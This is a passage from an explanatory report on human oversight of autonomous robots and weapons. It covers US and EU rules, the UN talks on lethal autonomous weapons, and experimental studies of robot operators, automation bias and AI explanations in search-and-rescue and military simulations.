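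Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, and all purely semi-autonomous weapons. Software that finds targets, ranks them and proposes them to an operator counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses which to attack. The military must still test such a weapon and certify that its operators have the right training. But the senior officials do not check whether operators can judge the proposals, even though the weapon is exempt because an operator makes the choice.

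Outsiders can't easily check how the reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A legislative provision in a collection kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover police, border agencies or the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out.

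The policy may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September, but no new text appears to be public. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

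In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes current practice as keeping a human in the loop and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's statements about autonomy concern the future.

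### Article 14: high-risk civilian systems

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 applies to AI that the Act classes as *high-risk*. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
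- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover most of what meaningful control requires, but they set no minimum time for a decision. They also don't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With these systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can lift this rule for police and border work.

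In the 2024 text, a robot's AI is high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification under certain EU laws, or if it serves a listed purpose, such as setting priorities for emergency services. Software that ranks survivors for rescue might therefore qualify, while a robot that only maps a mine probably would not. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to drones and road vehicles covered by the EU's safety laws for aircraft and cars.

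| Robot | Directive 3000.09 | Article 14 (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|
| US military drone that selects its own targets | Covered, usually with senior review | Exempt |
| US military robot that proposes targets to an operator | Covered, without senior review | Exempt |
| Unarmed US military scout | Not covered | Exempt |
| Civilian security robot that identifies strangers by their faces | Not covered | Covered, and two people must confirm a match |
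| Factory robot with AI as a safety component | Not covered | Covered if it needs outside certification |
| Civilian robot that only maps a mine | Not covered | Probably not covered |

An unarmed military scout falls outside both rules, although its mistaken report could lead someone else to attack the wrong house.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the EU has moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. During the negotiations, lawmakers discussed leaving machinery to its own safety law, so the 2024 text may no longer be reliable for determining which factory robots Article 14 covers.

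### What the UN talks produced

International talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

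Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, which can decide by majority vote, had backed a call for negotiations.

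The laws of war still apply to these weapons, and the experts had already agreed on some elements of a possible instrument. But countries have not agreed on how much control an operator must have, and the talks do not cover unarmed robots.

### The case against relying on the operator

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight most of them require. His evidence includes studies of automation bias and of officials who use computer predictions, for example about whether a defendant will reoffend. He did not study robot teams, so his conclusion applies to them only if operators have similar trouble spotting a machine's errors.

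Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm. An agency that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a person has to review the results. The review reassures the public and lawmakers, but the errors still get through. The same could happen with robots. If an operator accepts false alarms as readily as true ones, the review adds no information, yet the mission log would show that a person had checked every report.

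The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Drawing on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, she argues that the operator can become a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

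If the operator who has 12 seconds for each request approves a bad one, the log records their name, the time and the word "approved". It probably doesn't record who decided that one person should handle ten robots. Elish's argument is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants a person to make the final decision for the sake of accountability, because the person who answers for the failure may not be the one who could have prevented it.

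Military planners also object that waiting for a person can be dangerous. A ship under attack from many missiles at once may not survive if someone has to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09 therefore allows a supervised weapon to fire by itself in defence against equipment, without the senior review. The objection is much weaker when the target is a person, because a mistake does more harm and there is often more time to decide.

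### Proof, or responsibility higher up

Green's own remedy would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

For a robot team, such evidence could come from realistic missions with planted errors. Testers would count how many of the errors the operator catches and how many correct suggestions the operator rejects. Showing that an operator rarely misses an error takes many trials. If the operator caught all 30 planted errors, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the operator misses fewer than about 10% of errors. Showing a miss rate below 1% would require the operator to catch about 300 in a row. The planted errors would also need to resemble the machine's real ones, and operators who expect a test may be more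 alert than usual.

Directive 3000.09 already requires something similar for autonomous weapons that go through senior review, although the results are not public. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but the ability it lists for automation bias is only to "remain aware" of it. An operator who is aware of the bias can still follow a wrong suggestion.

Others would move responsibility to the designers and organisations that set the number of robots, the alert thresholds and the time for each decision. These choices largely determine whether an operator can catch an error. Directive 3000.09 partly supports this view, because its definition of a failure includes faulty human-machine interaction as well as human error. An investigator therefore has grounds to examine the interface as well as the operator.

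The danger is that nobody ends up responsible. A manufacturer can blame the customer's staffing, the customer can blame the detector, and each may be partly right. Naming one official to approve the whole arrangement, including the operator's workload, would reduce that risk. The operator could still be held responsible for carelessness, but only in decisions they had the time and information to make properly.

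### Where the two sides disagree on facts

Part of the disagreement is moral. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, and no test result would persuade someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill. For most other robots, the argument turns largely on questions that experiments and accident records could help to answer:

- **Does the operator add anything?** Defenders expect people to contribute knowledge that the robots lack. If robots do just as well by themselves on matched missions, that reason for a human decision loses much of its force.
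- **Can operators tell good suggestions from bad ones?** They have to do so at the workload of a real mission, and rejecting everything doubtful would waste the machine's help.
- **Does better design fix the problem?** Defenders think that more time, training and clearer screens can make oversight work. Green's case is much stronger if operators keep missing errors even under good conditions.
- **Does a human check make organisations less careful?** If they field robots that they would otherwise have held back, a weak check could cause more harm than having none.
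- **Who takes the blame after a failure?** Elish's account predicts that operators will often take it even when staffing or design left them little chance to intervene.

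## Whether an operator improves on robots left to run themselves

To test what an operator adds, Robinson and colleagues sent CSIRO Data61's robots through the same course in pairs of missions, one with an operator free to steer them and one without. Two expert operators took part. The robots found more objects when an operator could steer, but most of the difference came from one pair of missions. A person checked every detection in both versions, so the experiment could not measure how much that check helps.

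### Four hours in a cave

Robinson and colleagues began with the logs of four 60-minute runs in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland. CSIRO Data61 staged these runs itself after the Challenge's cave round was cancelled because of the pandemic. An operator supervised all four. Each run earned four points, one for each correctly reported object, so the team reported 16 of a possible 44 objects. Robots detected 14 of these, and the operator identified the other two by studying the map.

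The operators teleoperated the robots for less than nine minutes of the four hours (3.6% of the time), mainly to send them to new parts of the cave. Robinson and colleagues credit this redirection with two additional finds. But the run in which the robots moved least scored as many points as the others, and the researchers had no unsupervised runs from which to tell what the robots would have found anyway. Because the operators had steered so little that the robots might have managed alone, the researchers set up a controlled experiment.

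### Twelve missions at a test site

The experiment took place outdoors at CSIRO's site in Brisbane over three days. Each day the staff laid out a different course with temporary fences, barriers and barrels, and hid 16 objects in it. The two operators worked in separate sessions. Each first ran a 30-minute mission where he could steer the robots however he liked, then a second on the same course where the robots chose all their own movements. Most missions used two tracked robots and one legged robot, and one pair of missions added a second legged robot.

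In the autonomous missions, the operator still looked at each detection and decided whether to send it, because the detectors raised so many false alarms. He was not allowed to correct a wrong label or position. In every mission, safety observers followed the robots and could stop one that was about to damage itself or something else.

| Course and operator | Objects found with an operator steering | Objects found by robots steering themselves |
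|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

The paper gives the autonomous total as 81, but its mission-by-mission lists add up to 79. The other two are probably objects that operator 2 confirmed just after time ran out on course 2. A robot had detected one of them 31 seconds before the end, but the operator did not look at the photograph until 74 seconds later.

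The other measures also favoured the operator, except for the time it took to deal with each detection:

| Six missions of each kind | Operator steering | Robots steering themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered, in total | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² | 11% more |
| Distance travelled, in total | 9,455 m | 8,324 m | 14% more |
| Average time of first detection | 2:24 | 3:02 | 38 s sooner |
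| Average wait from detection to review | 1:43 | 1:08 | 35 s longer |
| Average wait from review to report | 1:41 | 0:31 | 70 s longer |

These percentages are relative to the autonomous missions. Robinson and colleagues report slightly smaller percentages because they divide each difference by the average of the two conditions.

The team found an average of 1.8 more objects per mission when an operator steered it. The difference varied so much across the six pairs that the 95% confidence interval runs from about one object fewer to five more, so the gain could be due to chance. The team made its first detection sooner with an operator in all six pairs, although in two of them by only three or four seconds.

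### One team that got stuck

Seven of the 11 extra objects came from operator 1's missions on course 2, where the staff had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. In the autonomous mission, the robots detected six objects in the first 12 minutes and 21 seconds and only one more, at 25:02. One robot got through the gap but went no further because its software created no task for it on the far side. An operator said afterwards that a short push past the gap, or a couple of waypoints, would have got it exploring again.

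The robots could sometimes pass this course without help. In operator 2's autonomous mission they found 14 objects, the same number as in each of the two missions with an operator steering. Two autonomous missions on the same course therefore differed by seven objects, as large as the biggest gap between missions with and without steering.

This suggests that the operators helped mainly by preventing bad runs. The lowest score was 14 with an operator and 7 without one. In a real disaster the team may get only one attempt, so avoiding the worst outcome could matter more than the average gain. But six missions are too few to show how often robots would get stuck like this, since one bad mission in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

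The courses may also have been too easy to show the operator's full value. In five of the six missions, the robots alone scored at least 13 out of 16, which left an operator little room to improve. By comparison, the best teams in the Challenge final scored 23 out of 40. The researchers also placed the radio relays in advance, because the robots could not choose where to drop them. In a real mission, the operator would also have to choose where to drop relays, and robots without an operator would lose contact sooner.

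### How far the two versions were comparable

The operator always steered in the first mission and watched in the second. The objects stayed in place between missions, so by the second he had already seen photographs of most of them. That must have made them easier to recognise, and probably explains part of the faster reviews in the autonomous missions. The robots did not use his knowledge to choose where to go, so the order matters less for the comparison of ground covered. But anything else that changed during a session, such as the weather or wear on the robots, affected one condition more than the other. Randomising the order would have spread these effects across both.

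The operators also changed how they worked during the experiment. After watching the robots run themselves, they said they trusted the software more and would intervene less. By the last day, one described his involvement in a mission he was free to steer as very minimal. The two conditions had become more alike, which would make the operator's effect look smaller.

Both men were experts, each with at least two years' experience of the system and about 50 runs as lead operator. One said in an interview that he had helped set up the experiment. They were probably close to the best operators these robots could have had, so the results are a poor guide to how a firefighter with a day's training would do.

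In the missions with an operator, he could correct the robots' reports as well as steer the robots. After the first mission, an operator said he had worked out the position of at least one object himself because the robot had put it in the wrong place. He thought nobody could have scored that point without an operator. Part of the 11-object difference may therefore come from correcting reports.

### What the operators did, and what it cost them

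When free to steer, the operators used directed autonomy for 70% of the mission and gave the robots no input for 12%. They teleoperated robots for an average of 2 minutes and 3 seconds per mission, just under 7% of 30 minutes. The paper reports this share as 7.6% in one place and 1.25% in another, without explaining the difference.

In interviews, operators gave several reasons for stepping in. The most common was to save time, for example by sending a robot straight to a promising area before it had finished exploring every corner nearby. They also drove robots through narrow gaps, kept them out of places where they might fall, and sent a second robot after one that had gone ahead alone. One operator spotted an open door near the end of a mission and spent about the last five minutes trying to get a robot through it. Mood may also have affected the decision. One man was in a worse mood than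 the day before because of trouble with the robots. He felt more need to intervene, but he wasn't sure whether this was because of his mood or a harder course.

The robots sometimes did better without an operator. After watching the final mission, one operator said, "I think the robots actually covered the course quicker than I did." According to the records, the robots detected the sixteenth object after 25:34 when they steered themselves and after 29:23 when he steered. On another occasion, in a cave, operators took over because they did not trust the software and made the robots roll over, which damaged their hardware.

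Steering also took attention away from the photographs. The average time from detection to report, calculated by adding the two average waits, was about 3 minutes 24 seconds when the operator steered and 1 minute 39 seconds when he only had to review. Familiarity with the objects explains some of the difference, and Robinson and colleagues note that nobody had asked the operators to be quick. Even so, the theory of limited attention predicts a longer wait. The delay could matter a great deal if the photograph shows an injured person.

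Both operators rated the missions they steered as significantly more demanding, mentally and physically, than those they only watched, and as needing more effort. They did not rate their own performance as better. One said watching was less stressful because he did not have to worry about making bad decisions, but more frustrating because he wanted to help.

There were too few safety incidents for the results to be of much use. In the missions with an operator, one robot fell into a ditch, and an observer stopped another on a steep ramp before it could fall. In the autonomous missions, one robot caught on some equipment, another fell, and a third pulled at a temporary fence. Robinson and colleagues describe this as a 34% reduction in the rate of stops, but it is only two incidents compared with three. The observers also changed the operators' job. One operator said he paid little attention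 to the robots' safety because he knew somebody was watching them.

### Operators with less practice

If experts help only now and then, a beginner may find it hard to tell when to step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested this with 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics, and five with substantial experience. Each person watched one simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation from that point to measure how much ground the robot covered.

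The robot covered significantly more ground after help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13), but novices may still have had an effect. Some improved the robot's coverage and some reduced it.

Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced participants, who gave the robot longer to recover. They usually did so because the robot had stopped, come close to a wall or gone back over old ground. One experienced participant still thought afterwards that they should have been more patient, because the robot had seemed about to choose a better task by itself. Most people put the waypoint close to the robot, but the experts pointed the robot away from the obstacle. In one scenario, novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow tunnel where it was going to get stuck.

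In another scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had little trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this mistake. Most participants had apparently used their one intervention earlier, when the robot did not need it.

Novices did not seem to realise how little they were helping. On average, they rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experts and 4.2 for the intermediate group, although eight of the 27 people did not answer. A team therefore can't use operators' confidence to decide who may take over a robot.

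These differences are less certain than the statistics suggest. The analysis appears to treat the 108 runs as independent, but 27 people did four runs each, and one person's habits affect all four, so the p-values for expertise are probably too small. There also seems to have been only one unassisted run in each scenario. If the robot happened to do unusually well or badly in that run, the comparison with every group would shift. With only five experts, one or two unusual people could also change the group's average.

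The task was also simpler than a real operator's. Participants watched one robot and had no detections to check, so they could give the robot their full attention. An operator with several robots is more likely to notice a problem late than to step in too early.

### Letting the robot ask for help

Most people in that study said they would rather the robot asked for help than have to notice the problem themselves, and novices felt this most strongly. One of Robinson and colleagues' experts wanted something similar. He could not tell that a robot had a motor fault until he checked it and saw that it had not moved.

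Four of the same researchers then built software to decide when a robot should ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple rule, such as "alert the operator when the robot has stopped", ignores whether help would be useful. The software learned from 134 simulated missions to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. It tends to ask when the first estimate is low and the second is high.

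The learned alerts were first tested with simulated operators, which imitated the waypoints that novices and experts had placed in the earlier study. When a simple rule triggered the alerts, the robots explored an average of 190 m² with novice help and 199 m² with expert help. With the learned alerts, they explored 217 and 232 m². Simulated novices therefore did better with the better-timed learned alerts than simulated experts did with the simple rule. However, the simulated operators all responded immediately, which real operators would not.

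The outdoor trial used a real legged robot and 20 people, mostly novices. Each supervised it for three 10-minute sessions, in random order, while also checking the objects it detected:

| Average per session | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and then progress | none | 47% | 63% |
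| Workload out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants explored 19% more ground with the learned alerts than with none, and reported a lower workload. Some said the alerts were most useful when they were busy with the photographs. This is good evidence that timing is a large part of the problem, because the people, the robot and the kinds of help people could give were the same throughout.

But somebody supervised the robot in every session, so the trial does not show whether any of these arrangements was better than having no operator. Novices without alerts might even have done worse than the robot alone. The researchers had run the robot unsupervised beforehand, but only to find out where it got into trouble.

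In simulation, they picked 40 states at random from the robot's missions and replayed each one twice under closely matched conditions, once with an intervention and once with the robot carrying on by itself. The robot explored 7.7 m² more after an intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²). This comparison measures the effect of steering more cleanly than any of the field missions, because the robot faced the same problem in the same place both times and nobody had reports to check. However, the interventions came from simulated operators, so the result applies to real operators only to the extent that the simulated ones resemble them.

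### When steering is not optional

Robinson and colleagues' operators had three or four robots, which kept exploring if nobody gave them orders. Steering is much less attractive when the team is large and the robots stand still without orders. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, by Wang, Lewis and Chien, describes an experiment in which 30 pairs of people were given 24 simulated robots to search an office building for victims. Half the pairs had to set waypoints for the robots. For the other half, the robots planned their own routes, and people drove a robot only when it got stuck. All the pairs looked for victims in the video and marked them on the map.

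Pairs of operators whose robots steered themselves found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for pairs who steered the robots. Both groups found about the same number per square metre, so the gain came from searching more ground. The pairs who steered could not keep all 24 robots busy. On average, they gave no waypoints to four robots and only one set to about eight others.

The one disadvantage of the self-steering robots was that their operators more often failed to mark victims who appeared on camera. This happened 70 times per session, against 43 times for the pairs who steered. With almost every robot moving, there was more video to watch. The robots also planned their routes from laser maps alone, while people could choose routes that gave the camera a better angle.

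In an earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, each person worked with 12 robots. People who only had to explore covered about as much ground as people who also had to look for victims, and reported a similar workload. People who only had to look for victims found twice as many as those doing both jobs, with a much lower workload. The results suggest that steering can take up much of an operator's attention. With a team of this size, the operator's time was better spent looking for victims in the robots' pictures.

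These results are consistent with the field missions. When steering is optional, an operator can leave a robot alone while it is doing well, and experts did so most of the time. But if the robots need the operator to steer them, the team performs worse with every robot left waiting. Modern robots that explore by themselves have made optional steering possible for small teams, but none of these studies compared it with no steering for a team of 24.

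### Separating steering from confirming

To tell how much each job contributes, researchers would need to vary them separately. That makes four kinds of mission, of which Robinson and colleagues ran two:

| | Software decides which reports to send | A person decides which reports to send |
|---|---|---|
| Robots choose their own movements | Not tested | The autonomous missions |
| A person can steer | Not tested | The missions with an operator steering |

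Comparing the two rows gives the value of steering, and comparing the two columns gives the value of confirming. The four results together would also show whether doing one job makes the operator worse at the other. If steering adds four objects when software sends the reports but only two when the operator also has to send them, divided attention probably explains the difference.

A fair rule for the software would be to send each detection that scored above a threshold chosen before the mission, with the same limit on reports that the operator has. DARPA's rules allowed a computer to forward reports without a person checking them, so a team could have tried this in the Challenge. The person who confirms should also be allowed to make the same changes in both rows, including correcting a label or a position.

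Part of this experiment needs no new missions, because when the robots choose their own movements, the operator's decisions about reports do not affect where they go. Researchers could replay the recorded detections from the six autonomous missions, at their original times, to software and to any number of operators who had never seen the course. With 16 objects in each mission and many false alarms among the detections, this would give a reasonable first estimate of what a human check adds.

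Steering can't be tested on a recording, because a robot that turns left instead of right sees different things from then on. If the differences between pairs vary as much as they did in Brisbane, detecting a real gain of 1.8 objects per mission would take about 20 matched pairs. Researchers should randomise the order, use harder courses where robots miss more on their own, and recruit more than two operators, including some from outside the team that built the system. Simulation can supply far more pairs, and restarting from the same state, as Jiang and colleagues did, removes most of the effect of luck.

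The trial should count correct reports as well as ground covered. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams in which some robots explored while others led victims to an exit, with software as the supervisor. The robots completed more of their search when the supervisor assigned tasks than they did by sharing information. But more exploration did not necessarily lead to more rescues, because finding victims faster also gives the guiding robots more to do.

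## Whether operators can tell good suggestions from bad ones

Having a person confirm the robots' reports helps only if that person accepts right suggestions more often than wrong ones. Overall accuracy may not show this. If an aid is right 90% of the time, an operator who accepts every suggestion is also right 90% of the time but never catches an error. Experiments therefore need to measure separately how often people accept correct suggestions and how often they reject wrong ones. In the warehouse trials, some operators followed over 98% of the advice, but that rate alone can't show whether they would have noticed bad advice.

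### Following, missing and not checking

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the operator follows a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, for example by reporting a "rope" when the photograph shows a cable with a plug on the end. In an *error of omission*, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a survivor who appears in a robot's video without a box round them. Errors of commission are easier to study because the log records what the operator approved, whereas outside an experiment nobody may ever learn that the operator missed a survivor.

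People are also poor at predicting their own errors. In aviation research, every pilot who got a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down, but the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

*Complacency* means checking too little. An operator who sends reports without opening the photographs is complacent, but makes no errors as long as the detector is right. Another operator might study a photograph for a minute and still accept the wrong label. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what each operator looked at and for how long, as well as what they decided.

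An operator may also accept a wrong suggestion because they have no good reason to reject it, so accepting one does not prove bias. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) raise this possibility in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* about people who work with a route-planning assistant. If four of the assistant's six suggestions are right and the operator has no other information, the best policy is to accept all six, although two will be wrong. To justify rejecting one, the operator needs evidence that is more than twice as likely if the suggestion is wrong as if it is right.

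### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine, which is tiring, and take over when something happens that it can't handle. These cases are rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets the daily practice that used to prepare them for such cases. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation than before.

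Robot operators can get little practice at driving. In the cave runs at Chillagoe, robots were under direct control for only 3.6% of the time. At that rate, an operator would need nearly 280 hours of missions to get ten hours of driving, and much of that driving would be in places where the robot had already failed. The experts in Brisbane had done about 50 runs, but an operator who starts with a highly autonomous team may never build up that experience.

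As a detector improves, the operator sees fewer errors in its suggestions and has less reason to expect one. The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise, because better training has removed the obvious ones.

One response is to leave the operator some of the routine work. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level of automation kept people partly involved. The participants noticed more of what was happening but did not understand it any better. This gain is modest for an operator whose hardest task is working out why a robot has stopped.

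### When RoboLeader was wrong

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes *compliance*, acting when an alert sounds, from *reliance*, assuming all is well when no alert sounds. False alarms should weaken compliance, and missed events should weaken reliance. A paper by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) compares the two kinds of error in simulated robot missions.

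The operators worked with RoboLeader, which proposed new routes that they could accept or change. In a first experiment with 30 people, its proposals were always right. Missions took 20.7 minutes with RoboLeader and 23.8 without it, not counting the time people spent changing routes. People found about the same share of the targets either way.

The second experiment introduced errors. Forty people each ran two missions with four robots, looking for ten armed insurgents among hundreds of civilians. They also watched four gauges and answered a recorded question every 30 seconds. Ten people used each version of RoboLeader:

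- The 60% false-alarm version proposed all five route changes that the mission required and four that it didn't.
- The 90% false-alarm version proposed the same five and one unnecessary change.
- The 60% miss version proposed only two of the ten required changes.
- The 90% miss version proposed eight of the ten.

All the operators knew which kind of error to expect. Each real event added an icon to the map, so operators could check RoboLeader's proposal by looking for the icon. If RoboLeader missed an event, they had to spot the new icon themselves.

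| Average result | False-alarm versions | Miss versions |
|---|---|---|
| Route-editing score | 97% with both | 66% (60% version), 76% (90% version) |
| Insurgents found | 84% | 59% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 20% | 35% |

Misses harmed the search more than false alarms did. Chen and Barnes suggest that people kept checking the map for new events and so watched less of the robots' video. This fits another result, that people with the miss versions were better at answering questions such as which areas the robots had searched. People also found about as many insurgents with the worse miss version as with the better one, although they had eight routes to change by themselves instead of two. Watching for events therefore seems to have harmed the search more than redrawing routes did. However, the miss versions had twice as many real events as the false-alarm versions,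 which may explain part of the difference between them.

Chen and Barnes don't report separate scores for right and wrong proposals, but their averages give some indication of how many of RoboLeader's misses people caught. With the 60% miss version, people made 6.6 of the ten required changes on average. Even if they accepted both proposals, they must have found at least 4.6 of the eight events that RoboLeader missed, or 58%. With the 90% version, they made 7.6 changes, fewer than the eight they would have made by accepting every proposal and looking for nothing else.

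The false-alarm score is harder to interpret. Chen and Barnes label it "correct" in their table but describe it in the text as the share of routes that people edited. With the 60% version, the averages match six exceptions among 180 proposals, 80 of which were false alarms. People therefore rejected at least 92% of the false alarms if the score counts correct decisions, but accepted at least 92% of them if it counts edited routes. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about whether operators could tell good proposals from bad ones.

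The percentages in the versions' names can also mislead. The 60% version proposed two of ten required changes, which sounds like 20% reliability. The label works if RoboLeader also rightly proposed nothing on ten other occasions, since it would then have been right 12 times out of 20. The rule of thumb in a review by Wickens and Dixon, that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none, has the same problem. In the earlier example of a thousand images, the detector classifies 900 of them correctly, or 90%, yet 84% of its alerts are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be 98% reliable but would miss everything it was meant to find.

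People differed in how well they coped with misses. With the 60% miss version, those who rated themselves as good at focusing and shifting attention made 73% of the route changes, while the others made 60%. The two groups scored the same with the 90% version. Trust questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between the false-alarm and miss versions, even though performance did, so asking operators how much they trust an aid is a poor substitute for watching how they use it.

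In *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) tested alarms that were 90% or 50% reliable. One display listed every current alarm, and another showed only the problem that was quickest to fix. Operators performed equally well with both. This suggests that software can direct an operator's attention without lowering performance, even when it makes mistakes. However, an overall comparison can't show how many robots with missing alarms the operators noticed.

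### Showing the reasons for a suggestion

An operator who can see why the software suggests something might spot a mistake in its reasoning. Wright and colleagues tested this with people who supervised a convoy of three vehicles: their own, a drone and a ground robot. When something happened on the route, the RoboLeader software suggested a detour. Two of its six suggestions in each scenario were wrong. One group saw no reasons for the suggestions, another saw reasons, and a third saw reasons plus information that made the situation more ambiguous.

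In the first experiment, people had information only about the current route, and giving reasons reduced complacent behaviour. The additional information increased complacency again and made performance worse. In the second experiment, the map also showed what was happening on the suggested detour. Reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Perhaps the reasons in the first experiment made up for information that people lacked. If so, showing operators the evidence may be more useful than explaining a conclusion they can't check.

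Giving operators too many reasons for a suggestion can be as bad as giving them none. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also reports that performance fell and automation bias rose as the amount of reasoning increased further. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), by the same researchers, suggests from eye movements that people who saw no reasons made errors probably because they were complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed. Their *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016) found that the extra information also took more effort. These papers appear to draw on the same series of experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than four separate studies would be.

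A larger experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), looked separately at right and wrong advice. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, all of which could change with conditions such as rain. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw little more than the recommendation and the importance of each factor. For the other half, they also saw graphs showing how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores.

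With the graphs, people accepted more of the correct recommendations but did not reject significantly more of the wrong ones, even though the graphs contained the clues they needed. If the software had failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and if it had miscalculated the effect, the graph showed the wrong number. People still had to compare the graph with the map to find the mistake, and a missing symbol is easy to overlook.

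Overall accuracy alone would not have shown this. Suppose people reject 60% of wrong recommendations with or without graphs, but graphs raise their acceptance of correct ones from 85% to 92%. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 84%, even though people still accept 40% of the wrong recommendations.

With the graphs, people made correct decisions faster and rated their workload slightly lower. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had an assistant recommend plans for several vehicles and made it wrong in three of eight missions. According to the review of earlier work in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people in that study also used the advice more accurately when they could see more of the reasoning, without taking longer or reporting more workload.

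Explanations therefore look most useful when operators reject good advice because they don't understand its purpose, as may have happened with the warehouse's two-step plans. They are much less dependable for catching bad advice. Some evidence suggests that people use them better when they expect errors. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which the 2024 paper cites, people learned beforehand how reliable the software would be. More detailed explanations helped them reject bad advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high.

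### Displaying the machine's confidence

About half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, and learned that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. In principle this should help, because an operator needs much stronger evidence to overrule the first kind of recommendation than the second.
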